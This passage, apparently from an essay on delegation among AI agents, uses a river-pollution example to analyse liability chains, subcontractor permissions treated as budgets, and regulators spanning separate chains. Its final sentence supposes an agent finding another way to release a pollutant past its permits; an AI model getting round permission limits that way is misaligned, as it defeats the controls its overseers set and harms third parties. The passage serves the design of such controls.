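Passing liability up the chain often gives the same result as the counterfactual test. An agent that could have avoided the harm by refusing the task or doing it safely itself remains responsible after delegating it, like the dean who passes a file to the committee.

Limited permissions can also work well. If software stops each factory from releasing more than 10 kg of its 20 kg, the void closes, as in the earlier example with smaller stocks. With a limit of 7 kg, the factories can't kill the fish even together. But Tomašev and colleagues require only that a subcontractor's permissions cover part of what the delegator may do. If A may release 7 kg and permits two subcontractors to release 5 kg each, both permissions follow this rule, but the subcontractors can together release 10 kg. Permissions for anything that adds up should therefore work like a budget, where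 whatever a subcontractor receives is subtracted from what its delegator has left.

The larger gap is between chains. Suppose each factory has its own owner, who hires an agent, which hires another to operate the outlet. Every contract permits dumping, every report is true, and each owner accepts liability for breaches in their own chain. Both outlets open and the fish die, but nobody has broken a contract, and neither owner could have guaranteed that the fish would survive. To close this void, the designer needs something that covers both chains, such as a law against dumping or a supervisor at the shared pipe. A river authority could also issue all the permits and keep their total below 15 kg. The owners could then divide their permits among any number of agents without endangering the fish, as long as no agent found another way to release the pollutant.
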